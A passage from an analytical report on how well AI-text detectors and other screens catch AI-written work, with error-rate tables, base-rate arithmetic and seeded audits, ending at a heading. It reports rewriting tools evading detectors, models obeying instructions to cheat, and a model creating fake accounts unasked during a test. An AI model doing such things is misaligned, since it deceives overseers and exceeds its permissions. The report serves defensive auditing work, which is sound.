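*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* tested three complete manuscripts written with chatbots in 2025. Their plagiarism-check scores were 14%, 19% and 26%, and no single source accounted for more than 5%. According to the study, these scores would not have triggered an automatic warning at a journal.

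Those scores are not especially low by human standards. In *Plagiarism in submitted manuscripts*, a study from before chatbots, the 333 manuscripts that reviewers judged honest had an average score of 11.5%, and the 66 they judged plagiarised averaged 25.8%. The highest-scoring AI manuscript therefore scored about the same as the average plagiarised one. But some honest manuscripts scored as high as 39% and some plagiarised ones as low as 9%, so an editor who saw 26% would have had to look at the matches to judge whether the manuscript was plagiarised. In the AI manuscript, the matches were scattered across many sources.

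Text matching can still catch a chatbot that copies. In *Using GPT-4 to write a scientific review article*, the text-matching score was 10% when the model worked from an outline and 34% when it also had source papers, partly because it copied a couple of passages from them.

For an ordinary essay, though, a low similarity score is now weak evidence of who wrote it. An instructor may still count it in the student's favour. And if students who used to copy start using chatbots instead, high scores will become rarer, and plagiarism will appear to be going away in the university's figures.

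### How AI-text detectors work

Many institutions have added a second screen, a detector that estimates whether a machine wrote the text. Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, define the entropy of a text as

entropy = −(1/N) × the sum of log P(each token, given the tokens before it)

Entropy measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, based on the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. Perplexity is the same measure on an exponential scale. In a collection of Czech journalism and books, the average entropy was 3.30 for human texts and 2.14 for their AI-written counterparts.

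The gap between the human and AI texts depends on the type of writing. Czech thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34, much closer to the AI texts than to the other human texts, probably because abstracts are more formulaic than novels.

Other detectors learn from examples. The developer collects texts that people wrote, has AI models write similar ones, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Al Ali and colleagues built a simple one from the Czech collection. It wrongly flagged only 1.0% of new human texts from the same collection, but 80.2% of the old thesis abstracts. Commercial detectors are much more sophisticated, but a university still can't judge from a vendor's accuracy figure for news articles how well the detector will work on lab reports.

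A detector normally gives each text a score, and the user or vendor chooses a threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold flags fewer honest writers but misses more AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compares two ways to choose the threshold. One picks the threshold with the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-flag rate. This gives a one-point rise in the false-flag rate the same weight as a one-point rise in the miss rate. That seems wrong for a class where nine essays in ten are honest, because one percent of the honest essays is nine times as many essays as one percent of the AI-written ones.

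The other way is to set a "policy cap" on the false-flag rate, say 0.5%, and choose the threshold that catches the most AI text within that limit. A university that worries mainly about false accusations should prefer this, but to set the threshold properly it needs a sample of writing its own students did without AI.

The choice can matter more than the detector. With a threshold of 0.5, the commercial detector Originality.ai missed 37% of the texts by one AI model. With a separate threshold tuned for each type of writing, it missed at most 4.5% of any type by any of the four models tested. (The tuning used the same texts as the test, which flatters the result.)

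### Error rates in independent tests

Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established authors and on AI passages, some written from a basic request and others imitating a particular author's style.

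*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of published papers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used almost 7,500 real applications to a US master's programme, each with about five essays. Three of the six years of applications predate ChatGPT, so every flag on an essay from those years was a mistake.

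| Test | Detector | False-flag rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | Pangram | 0% | 97–99% |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 97% to nearly 100% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 63–97% |
| | RoBERTa (free, older) | 95% | 98% or more |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 100%; 90% for imitations |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 99%; 89% for imitations |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | Over 99%; 82% for imitations |
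| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% on abstracts from 2013–15 | 97% |
| | GPTZero | 0% on abstracts from 2013–15 | About 85% |
| Isley and colleagues | Pangram | 0–0.1% per essay | Unknown |
| | GPTZero | 0.1–0.3% per essay | Unknown |

The best commercial detectors are now very good at telling untouched human writing from text written entirely by AI. One free detector caught nearly all the AI text only because it flagged nearly everything.

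As with liveness checks, a detector that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some in use. With no false flags among 1,992 passages, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 15 in every 10,000 honest submissions. For Epoch AI's 495 passages, it could be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because each author contributed five passages.

The detection rates are less reliable. In Epoch AI's test, about a quarter of the scientific passages that imitated an author got past each detector, and Epoch AI tried no other way of disguising AI text. Tests of automated rewriting tools, which some companies sell for avoiding detection, produced conflicting results. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram performed well against one such tool, while GPTZero missed about half the texts or more in most categories. In Karr and colleagues' test, which used a different tool, both detectors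 caught less than 4% of the texts. Good performance against one rewriting tool is therefore weak evidence that a detector will perform well against another.

Isley and colleagues couldn't measure a detection rate because nobody knows which recent applicants used AI, but they could show that many did. Although the programme prohibited AI, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in 2025, compared with an average of 0.8% before ChatGPT. False positives can't explain such a large rise unless human writing has changed enormously.

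The admissions office did not use a detector. Five of its staff tried to recognise AI essays themselves and scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.5. That is a poor basis for an accusation. In a University of Reading study of exam marking, markers also did poorly at noticing AI work.

### Editing and mixed authorship

These tests mostly compare texts written entirely by a person with texts written entirely by an AI. Plenty of student work combines the two, and it isn't obvious how a detector should classify it.

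Karr and colleagues had an AI model rewrite human-written abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. They see this as a risk to honest students whose university allows help with language. That concern is fair, though the AI was free to do more than correct grammar. At a university that prohibits AI rewriting, the same flags would be correct.

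The same detector can therefore have a low false-flag rate under one rule and a high one under another. For this reason, *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that developers should build and test detectors for particular uses. It finds that false flags remain a major problem under some definitions of AI text, even for Pangram.

Some detectors also give a "mixed" verdict, which is much less reliable than an "AI" verdict. In the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.2–0.5% of applicants as AI users when only its "AI" verdicts counted, and 6–12% when "mixed" verdicts counted too. Identifying which sentences a machine wrote is harder still. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research in which detectors did poorly on short segments, on texts that often switched between human and AI writing, and on AI sentences that a person had edited.

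Even editing by a human can change a detector's result. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native English writers, before and after professional editing. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing cut one detector's false-flag rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 19.9% to 27.3%. The author and content were the same in both versions, so these detectors were partly measuring style.

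### Non-native writers

The best-known criticism of AI detectors is that they discriminate against people writing in a second language. It comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, summarised by Al Ali and colleagues. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by Chinese students, but only 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The usual explanation is that people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictable sentences.

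According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin responded that its detector showed a significant difference only in texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. The paper also mentions anecdotal reports that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

Later tests of newer detectors have been more reassuring. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-flag rate for international applicants, or for those who had submitted English-test scores. Al Ali and colleagues tested three kinds of detector on Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Essays by learners of Czech were less predictable than those by native speakers, because grammatical mistakes make the next word harder to guess.

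But the original pattern in English remains. When Al Ali and colleagues measured the 2023 essays with a newer language model, the Chinese students' essays were still more predictable, at 2.50 against 2.99. The better detectors seem to rely less on that difference now. False flags were also so rare in the admissions data that only a fairly large gap between groups would have shown up.

Free detectors vary widely in reliability. Park and colleagues tested 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT, and the false-flag rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The study has no native-speaker comparison, so it can't show bias, but an instructor who pastes an essay into a free detector may be using one that often flags human writing. The 2023 result no longer describes the leading commercial products, but it is still a good reason to find out which detector somebody used.

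### What a flag proves about one student

A detector's error rates describe a large collection of texts, so they don't by themselves give the chance that a particular flag is wrong. That chance also depends on how common AI writing is. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) discusses this problem after a public dispute over whether an LLM had written a prize-winning short story.

If 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-generated and a detector has a 1% false-flag rate, it will wrongly flag 9 of the 900 human-written essays, however many AI-generated ones it catches.

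| | 90% detection | 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Generated essays flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Honest essays flagged | 9 | 9 |
| All flags | 99 | 39 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 23% |
| Generated essays that pass | 10 | 70 |

If students find ways to avoid the detector and detection falls from 90% to 30%, the university sees 39 flags instead of 99. The detector now misses 70 generated essays, and each accusation is much more likely to be false, but the university may conclude from the drop in flags that students are using less AI.

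The share of wrong flags also rises when cheating is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays were generated, a detector that catches 90% of generated essays would flag 9 of them and about 10 honest ones, so more than half its flags would be wrong. With a false-flag rate of 0.1%, closer to the best results above, it would flag only about one honest essay.

Students also hand in more than one essay, which raises their chance of being falsely flagged. GPTZero falsely flagged 0.1–0.3% of admissions essays, which amounted to 0.5–1.4% of applicants. If a detector falsely flags 1% of essays and its errors are independent, an honest student who submits 20 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. The errors probably aren't independent, since a student's style stays much the same from essay to essay. Fewer students would then be falsely flagged, but some would be flagged several times, and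 an instructor could easily mistake the repeated flags for confirmation of cheating.

Requiring a second detector to agree can reduce false accusations. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both flagged 5,278 of them, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of honest essays and their mistakes are independent, both will flag only one honest essay in 10,000.

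Detectors that make unrelated mistakes on average web pages may still make the same mistakes on a particular group of writers. In the 2023 study, 19.8% of the Chinese students' essays were flagged by all seven detectors. If the detectors' mistakes had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 3% at most. A student's style that misleads one detector may also mislead the second.

An accused student also has less to respond to when the accusation comes from an AI detector. A plagiarism report shows the copied passage next to its source, and anyone can compare them. An AI detector returns a verdict and a score but, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out, no such evidence.

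### Why universities keep or drop the tools

Several American universities have turned detectors off. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quotes statements from Yale, Cornell, Vanderbilt and others. Washington State University cancelled its contract in February 2026, after estimating in a memo that almost 1,500 of nearly 150,000 assignments in one term had probably been flagged in error. The university got that figure by assuming a false-positive rate of 1%, not by counting errors. At GPTZero's rates on admissions essays, the figure would be 150 to 450.

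Washington State's other reason is stronger. According to Token Runner, the university's hearing boards found the student "not responsible" in a third of the AI cases they heard from 2023 to 2025, because the detector's result was the only evidence. A more accurate detector wouldn't fix that if the boards want evidence they can examine.

Detector makers reply that universities formed their opinions on old technology. Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* cites Jabarian and Imas's results. Pangram has a point, since Vanderbilt made its decision in August 2023, and the independent tests support the company's claims for text that is wholly human or wholly AI, though much less for edited text. None of the four evaluations in the table above covers Turnitin's detector, so a university that uses it can't rely on Pangram's results.

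Recent departures from Turnitin in Britain were not verdicts on its accuracy. Southampton left over the use of students' work to train AI, according to *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026), though Turnitin denies the accusations. *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have also decided not to renew, and *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that University College London is reviewing its relationship with the company. Turnitin has postponed the disputed change to its licence until at least September 2027. In the United States, Arcadia University dropped Turnitin's AI detection because of new contract terms, according to its page *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026).

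Other universities have kept detectors but reduced their role. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, asked nine South African universities about their policies. Some had stopped using detectors, one had never used them, and many said a detector's result can't be conclusive evidence of misconduct. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking the student to explain the work. Some universities are moving towards supervised or oral assessment. A university that uses a detector only to decide whom to talk to can tolerate more false flags than one that punishes students based on the score, but it will still miss students whose AI-generated essays pass the detector.

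## Why some failures are noticed and others are not

Universities argue about AI detectors largely because of false accusations, which come to light when a student appeals. Students don't appeal when a generated essay passes, so the instructor who accepted it will usually never find out, and the essay won't appear in the university's misconduct figures.

### How fewer flags can mean more misses

Let v be the share of sessions that are violations, d the detection rate and a the false-flag rate. In these symbols, the formula for the flag rate f is:

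f = vd + (1 − v)a

Missed violations make up v(1 − d) of all sessions.

Suppose 10% of sessions are violations, and the screen catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions. The screen then flags 6.9% of all sessions (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01) and misses the violations in another 4.0%.

Now half the violators switch to AI agents, which the screen detects only 2% of the time. The overall detection rate drops to 31%, halfway between 60% and 2%. Flags fall to 4.0% of sessions and misses rise to 6.9%. Just as many people are cheating and more of them get away with it, but the administrator sees 42% fewer flags.

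The figures can also look steady while cheating grows. In the last column of the table, the original violators carry on as before, and an equal number of new ones, all using agents, join them.

| | No agents | Half the violators switch | As many again join, with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 31% | 31% |
| Flag rate (visible) | 6.9% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
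| Missed violations (hidden) | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |

Cheating has doubled in that column, and the flag rate has barely moved.

The institution sees only f, but it can estimate v by rearranging the formula into v = (f − a) ÷ (d − a), as in the earlier estimate of agents on Prolific and MTurk. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the same equation, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The equation gives the right answer only if the values of d and a are right. An administrator who still assumed 60% detection after half the violators had switched would get 5.1% and conclude that cheating had halved.

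If d equals a, the screen flags violators as often as honest people. The flag rate is then the same however many violators there are, and the estimator fails because it divides by zero. The agents in the example come close to this, since the screen flags 2% of them and 1% of honest people. If every violator used an agent, the overall flag rate would be 1.1%, compared with 1.0% if nobody cheated.

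Misconduct figures from UK universities may show something similar. The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025) drew on freedom of information requests to 155 universities, of which 131 supplied some data. Proven plagiarism fell from 19 cases per 1,000 students to 15.2 in 2023–24, while proven AI misuse rose from 1.6 per 1,000 in 2022–23 to 5.1 in 2023–24. Early figures for the following year suggested about 8.5 cases of plagiarism and 7.5 of AI misuse per 1,000, which would lower the combined rate from 20.3 to 16.0. That same year, a separate survey found that 88% of students used AI for assessments.

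Much of that use was probably allowed, and the later figures are only projections. Students may also have been cheating less. But a university can't tell which explanation is right by counting proven cases. More than 27% of the universities that responded didn't yet record AI misuse as a separate category.

### What keeps a failure silent

When a check fails to catch an AI agent, someone may still discover the failure later. It is most likely to stay hidden when it leaves no evidence to examine, no victim complains, no other source reveals the truth, the institution counts only the cases it catches, and the agent that passes looks like a better candidate than an honest person.

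The table rates the five screens on these conditions. "Yes" means the condition usually holds, which helps hide the failure. The ratings are judgements, and a particular institution could do better or worse.

| Screen | No trace | No complaint | Truth never arrives | Only catches counted | Agent looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plagiarism check | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
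| Remote exam proctoring | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Identity check | No | No for stolen identities, yes for invented ones | Partly | Partly | No |
| CAPTCHA | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |

Failures of attention checks are the least likely to be noticed. An agent's answers look like a careful person's, and unless the researcher recorded typing or pasting, there is little other evidence to examine later. The respondent has been paid and has no reason to complain, and researchers rarely learn who their anonymous respondents were. Pollsters can eventually compare a poll with the election result, but polls can be a few points off for many reasons. Published studies usually report how many people they excluded, but that number omits undetected agents, and an agent like Westwood's looks like an unusually conscientious participant.

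After a plagiarism check, the university still has the essay and can examine it again with better tools. But Peter Scarfe of the University of Reading told The Guardian that AI misuse is "near impossible to prove". Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), based on the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities, found that the system increasingly relies on declarations, vivas (oral examinations) and admissions, all of which depend on what the student says.

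A plagiarism checker gives an AI-generated essay a low similarity score, as it would an original one. There is also no original author to complain, as there might be if the student had copied the essay. A later exam may show that the student doesn't understand the subject, but bad teaching or a bad day could explain that too.

People can know that a check has failed even when its figures look healthy. Luckhurst reports that the University of Westminster, one of the universities leaving Turnitin, called the company's plagiarism checker "largely ineffective against the most significant current integrity risk", meaning generative AI. Anyone who has watched a chatbot write an essay could reach that conclusion without misconduct statistics. But the university still can't use the checker to find out how many of its own students are affected.

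Remote proctoring gets slightly better ratings because it leaves a recording, though this may show only a candidate reading a screen. Honest candidates have a reason to complain if they know what happened, and one ACCA student did report a friend. Employers or later teachers may discover that someone with a good mark lacks the skills the exam was supposed to certify, but usually long after the exam and without any way to establish why.

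A bank keeps the document image, the selfie and a record of what the account did, so one absurd mismatch at ABN AMRO could lead to dozens of other accounts. How soon identity fraud is noticed also depends largely on whose identity was used. According to the Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2019), theft of a real person's identity usually comes to light sooner because the victim notices strange charges. An invented, or "synthetic", identity has no such person behind it, but the fraud still has victims. The Boston Fed's *A victimless crime?* (2022) describes people, often children, whose Social Security numbers fraudsters have used and who find out later that their credit is ruined. It estimates that losses from this kind of fraud were $20 billion in 2020.

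When an invented customer stops paying, the bank notices the loss but may write it off as ordinary bad credit, without learning that its identity check failed. According to Federal Reserve guidance, firms misclassify these losses, which leaves the extent of the fraud "widely unknown". These American sources describe invented identities in general and mostly predate convincing deepfakes, but the accounting problem would be the same.

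CAPTCHA failures are the easiest to notice, at least when the attacker wants many accounts. Thousands of fake accounts soon start posting spam, users complain, and the site can count the complaints. Someone who wants only 20 quiet accounts might never be noticed, so several of the "No" ratings would be too generous for a site that allows one vote or one bonus per person.

### When writing stops taking effort

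Effort can screen submissions even when nobody designed it to. If a paper takes months to write, few people will submit three in a month. Applicants will take more trouble over jobs that suit them if a good cover letter takes thought. Effort therefore limits how much arrives and helps the recipient sort it. AI can remove both effects, and the recipient will probably notice the increase in volume much sooner than the loss of help with sorting.

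On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Boboris (2026) writes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI, there was a practical limit, easy to see, on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and that moderators restrained the few people who were well above it. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

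An overload like this is hard to miss because it directly affects both the volunteers who do the work and honest authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says in a 404 Media article by Gault (2026) that a small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks. arXiv had already tightened its rules several times, for instance by requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one.

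The per-author cap did not stop submissions from growing. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September. One month is too little to judge the cap by, and it can't prevent more authors from submitting. Boboris calls the policy a stopgap.

The cap also limits submissions regardless of their quality. Avasthi (2026) objects that it restricts the amount of science on the record to what volunteers have time to handle, and points out that rejected submissions count towards the limit. A researcher with three good results in a month must hold one back, while someone with two worthless papers can submit both. That seems a fair criticism of the cap as a quality filter, though arXiv presents it mainly as a way to share out moderators' time.

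In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 affected the sorting of job applicants by cover letter. They compared the market on Freelancer.com before and after the release. Employers post small jobs on the website, and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data covers about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

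Galdin and Silbert had an AI model grade how well each letter fitted its job, using nine criteria such as whether the applicant had understood the task. The five criteria about the specific job counted double, and scored zero if the letter was nearly identical to another by the same person. Galdin and Silbert also knew how long most applicants had spent between opening the job description and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

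Even that small effort was informative. Applicants who spent longer wrote better-tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers seemed to know this, since a letter one standard deviation better than average improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67.

From spring 2024 onwards, the same improvement was worth only $14.85. Letters written with the website's own AI tool scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT, and the AI-assisted letters that took longer tended to score lower. A well-tailored letter no longer predicted a five-star job. The later sample of hired workers was much smaller, but still large enough to reveal a link as strong as the old one. Time spent still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers cannot see how long a worker spent.

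The rise in applications was plainly visible, from an average of 29 per job before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. But the results a manager would normally check hardly changed. The hiring rate was 97% of its former level and the completion rate 99%. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which studied the same website, also found that cover letters had become less informative, but found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages.

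To estimate who would lose, Galdin and Silbert simulated the old market with cover letters that carried no information. The most able fifth of freelancers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers came out very slightly ahead, because wages fell by about 5%. Employers in that market would have had little reason to complain, and a good freelancer who lost a job would not have known why.

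The 19% and 14% figures come from a simulation, not counts of real hires. The simulated case is also more extreme than what happened, since employers still paid some attention to letters in 2024. The steady completion rate is ambiguous too, because hiring may have become worse without lowering it, or AI may have helped weaker programmers finish their jobs.

Employers, too, began to give less weight to a better cover letter soon after ChatGPT's release, and much less once the website introduced its writing tool in April 2023. They could learn because every job produces a result within days or weeks, feedback that survey researchers don't get. *Signaling in the Age of AI* adds that losing the cover letter as a signal could do more harm in job markets with fewer alternatives to it, and that employers may also be overwhelmed where applying is easier.

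### Whether any of this is new

People have always beaten these screens without AI. Students bought essays, survey-takers swapped tips, and spammers paid strangers to solve CAPTCHAs, so the screens did not work well even before agents arrived. Three supposed differences between agents and human cheats therefore need a closer look.

Agents are cheaper, which sounds like a difference of degree. But it has a large effect on how good a screen has to be. Leaving penalties aside, an attempt is worth making if

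chance of passing × reward > cost of the attempt

If a survey pays $1.50 and a human cheat values the time it takes at $1, cheating stops being worthwhile once a screen catches a bit over a third of attempts. If the cheat instead uses an AI agent at Westwood's figure of five cents per survey, the screen must catch nearly 97%. A mediocre screen could deter many human cheats because their time was worth something. The freelancers' letters lost much of their value when AI saved applicants a minute or two of work.

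Copies of one model also share their weaknesses. Westwood's agent made all ten of its errors on the same two questions, whichever persona it was using. Different models can share weaknesses too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found large correlations between different models' errors, though only on a limited set of tasks.

Suppose a screen misses 40% of cheats on average, and n of them try. If r is the correlation between any two results, the standard deviation of the share that gets through is

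√(0.4 × 0.6 × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n)

For 100 people who cheat independently, r is zero and the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, so the screen nearly always misses between 30 and 50 of them. If r is 0.2, the standard deviation rises to about 22 points. For 100 identical agents that always behave the same way, r is 1, and the screen stops either all of them or none.

Copies of an AI model act less independently of one another than human cheats do, though the difference is one of degree, since people share tips and leaked questions. This makes failures more sudden. A new model can lower a screen's detection rate within weeks, with no change in who is cheating or why. But a single good test may also catch every copy at once, which rarely happens with people.

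In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When a simple program reported for them and they set its goal on a dial from accuracy to profit, only about 15% chose full accuracy. People seem more willing to cheat when they don't have to state the lie explicitly.

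Köbis and colleagues also passed written instructions to human helpers and to AI models, in the die-roll task and a similar task about tax. When told to cheat as much as possible, the humans obeyed about 25–40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while the models obeyed about 60–95% of the time. A student who once needed a willing accomplice may therefore be able to use a model instead. The models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an explicit ban on lying in the instructions made them much more honest.

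However, pay in the die-roll task depended only on the reported number, so the experiment tested conscience more than fear of punishment. A university can still expel a student whose agent took the quiz, and Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Penalties have no deterrent effect only when an agent breaks a rule on its own initiative, but most of the cheating documented so far begins with a person who has something to lose.

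Few institutions ever measured how many human cheats their screens caught, so the 60% detection rate in the example may be too high. Some of what now looks like damage done by AI could come from an old weakness in the screens that nobody had tested for.

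## Auditing with seeded tests

A seeded test measures a screen's detection rate, which can't be calculated from the screen's flags alone. With the institution's permission, a tester sends known violations through the live screen and counts how many the screen flags.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress, has tested the government's health insurance marketplace this way since 2014. *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (Bagdoyan, 2025) describes the latest round, in which GAO applied for subsidised insurance in the names of 20 invented people. In September 2025, 18 of them still had coverage, with subsidies totalling more than $10,000 a month. GAO's staff did this without AI agents, but a test with agents would follow the same steps.

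### How to run one

The tester first needs permission from whoever runs the screen, because using a fake exam candidate without it is cheating. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which covers simulated cyberattacks on banks, is a useful guide because those tests are also secret and use live systems. It calls for a legal review beforehand, lets only a small "control team" inside the bank know about the test, and requires plans for accidents such as a system crash. AI agents may also do things nobody asked for, like the model that created fake accounts during AISI's cybersecurity test. The tester should therefore give them only accounts made for the audit and be able to stop them at any time.

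Next, the tester writes down what counts as a violation, what counts as a flag, and which cases to exclude. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reviews covert tests by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), whose testers try to carry prohibited items through US airport checkpoints. One TSA office sets its exclusion rules before testing begins, so that nobody can drop awkward results afterwards. It also picks airports at random, which is necessary for the results to apply to airports in general.

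The seeded violations should come from unmodified, publicly available agents. Developing a way to evade the screen would create a method that cheats could use, and a tester can demonstrate a weakness without one. If an unmodified agent gets through 80% of the time, a cheat who actively tries to evade the screen should do at least as well, so the measured miss rate is a lower bound.

A seeded test needs more than one agent. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine publicly available agents through a survey 40 times each, without tuning them to beat its checks. A background bot score caught two of the agents on every run and never caught three others. Its average detection rate was 34%, but a tester who had tried only one agent could have reported anything from 0% to 100%. Using several agents is also affordable, since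 none cost more than $1.81 per survey to run.

The staff who operate the screen must not know which cases are fake. At one airport, a screener told GAO that colleagues often recognised local tests because the testers always used the same bag. At another, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched, but failed many of those run by testers from headquarters. Nationally, detection rates were also higher in local checkpoint tests than in headquarters tests. According to an earlier GAO report, TSA had already found one programme's results unreliable in 2015 and hired a contractor to check them independently.

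AI-written test cases can also be too easy to detect because they resemble each other. *Susceptibility of Assessment Types to AI-Generated Content in Digital Health* found that the same request, entered from different accounts, produced very similar answers, which a single marker could easily recognise as AI-generated. A real marker who saw only one such answer would have nothing to compare it with, so the test would overstate the detection rate.

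The tester records whether the screen flagged each case and what the institution then did. The insurance marketplace, for example, asked some of GAO's invented applicants for documents, received none, and covered them anyway. Runs that the agent abandons need their own category. In Xu and Malkin's tests of commercial agents, only 38 of 90 runs finished, partly because of refusals. Counting the other 52 as detections would wrongly give the survey's checks a 58% detection rate.

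Including some honest cases helps the tester measure the false-flag rate. The tester then removes every seeded case before it can affect anyone else's grade, data or money, and tells the staff what happened. The report should give the detection rate, the number of cases, the date and the range of agents used.

### AI-written answers in Reading's exams

In the best-known seeded test with AI, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted answers written by GPT-4 to five unsupervised online psychology exams at the University of Reading in summer 2023. They described the test in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024). The university's ethics lead classed the project as quality assurance, and senior staff approved it. IT staff created accounts for 33 invented students, and the university paid for extra marking.

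The researchers submitted GPT-4's answers after only light formatting and the removal of reference lists. They kept these to about 5% of the submissions for each exam, partly because a large number of similar answers might have stood out. Academics and trained PhD students marked the exams anonymously and did not know about the test.

| Exam | Real submissions | AI submissions | AI submissions flagged |
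|---|---|---|---|
| First year, short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 |
| First year, short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 |
| Second year, short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 |
| Second year, essay | 250 | 14 | 0 |
| Third year, essay | 42 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 1,134 | 63 | 4 |

Markers flagged four of the 63 AI submissions, so 94% went undetected. This count includes flags for any kind of poor practice, and only two of the four mentioned AI.

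The AI submissions that escaped detection also earned higher grades than the real students' work, on average by just over half a classification boundary, or a little more than five percentage points. Only 16% of real submissions beat the median AI grade in the same exam. Scarfe and colleagues also report an 83.4% chance that the AI submissions would outperform an equal number of randomly chosen real ones. That figure is an average across exams that differed widely. The chance was nearly 100% in four exams but 19% in the third-year essay, which had only three AI submissions.

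AI work doesn't always get better grades than human work. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave AI-written physics essays an average of 66.4 and human-written ones 66.2. Even an average grade helps hide AI work. At Reading, a second person reviewed failing and flagged submissions but only a random sample of the rest, so a competent AI answer was less likely to be reviewed.

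The 6% measures how often markers reported a suspicion, and they may have had others they didn't report. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that academics may hesitate to flag work when they can't confirm that AI wrote it. This matters less when staff know they are looking for AI, as the admissions officers tested by Isley and colleagues did. An announced test like that measures how well staff can distinguish AI writing from human writing, whereas a covert test measures how often they act on it.

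The false-flag rate in Reading's test is unknown because Scarfe and colleagues don't report how many real submissions the markers flagged. If markers flagged 6% of honest students' work, the same rate as for the AI submissions, their flags would not help distinguish the two. The real submissions would have made poor controls anyway, since some of those students had probably used AI.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and work by newer models is probably harder for unaided markers to detect. One warning sign at Reading was a citation to a paper that didn't seem to exist, a mistake AI tools make less often now that they can search the web. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that people in short conversations could not reliably tell three AI systems, given suitable instructions, from a human. Newer models might also do better on the third-year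 essay, which Scarfe and colleagues thought required more abstract reasoning.

However, Reading's exam system had no AI detector in 2023, and the best detectors now catch nearly all unedited AI text. A university that has since added a detector might well flag much more than 6% of submissions like these, at least until students start editing them. The University of Reading's *AI generated exam answers go undetected in real world blind test* describes the university as one of those developing new policies and guidance in response.

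### Undercover candidates in proctored exams

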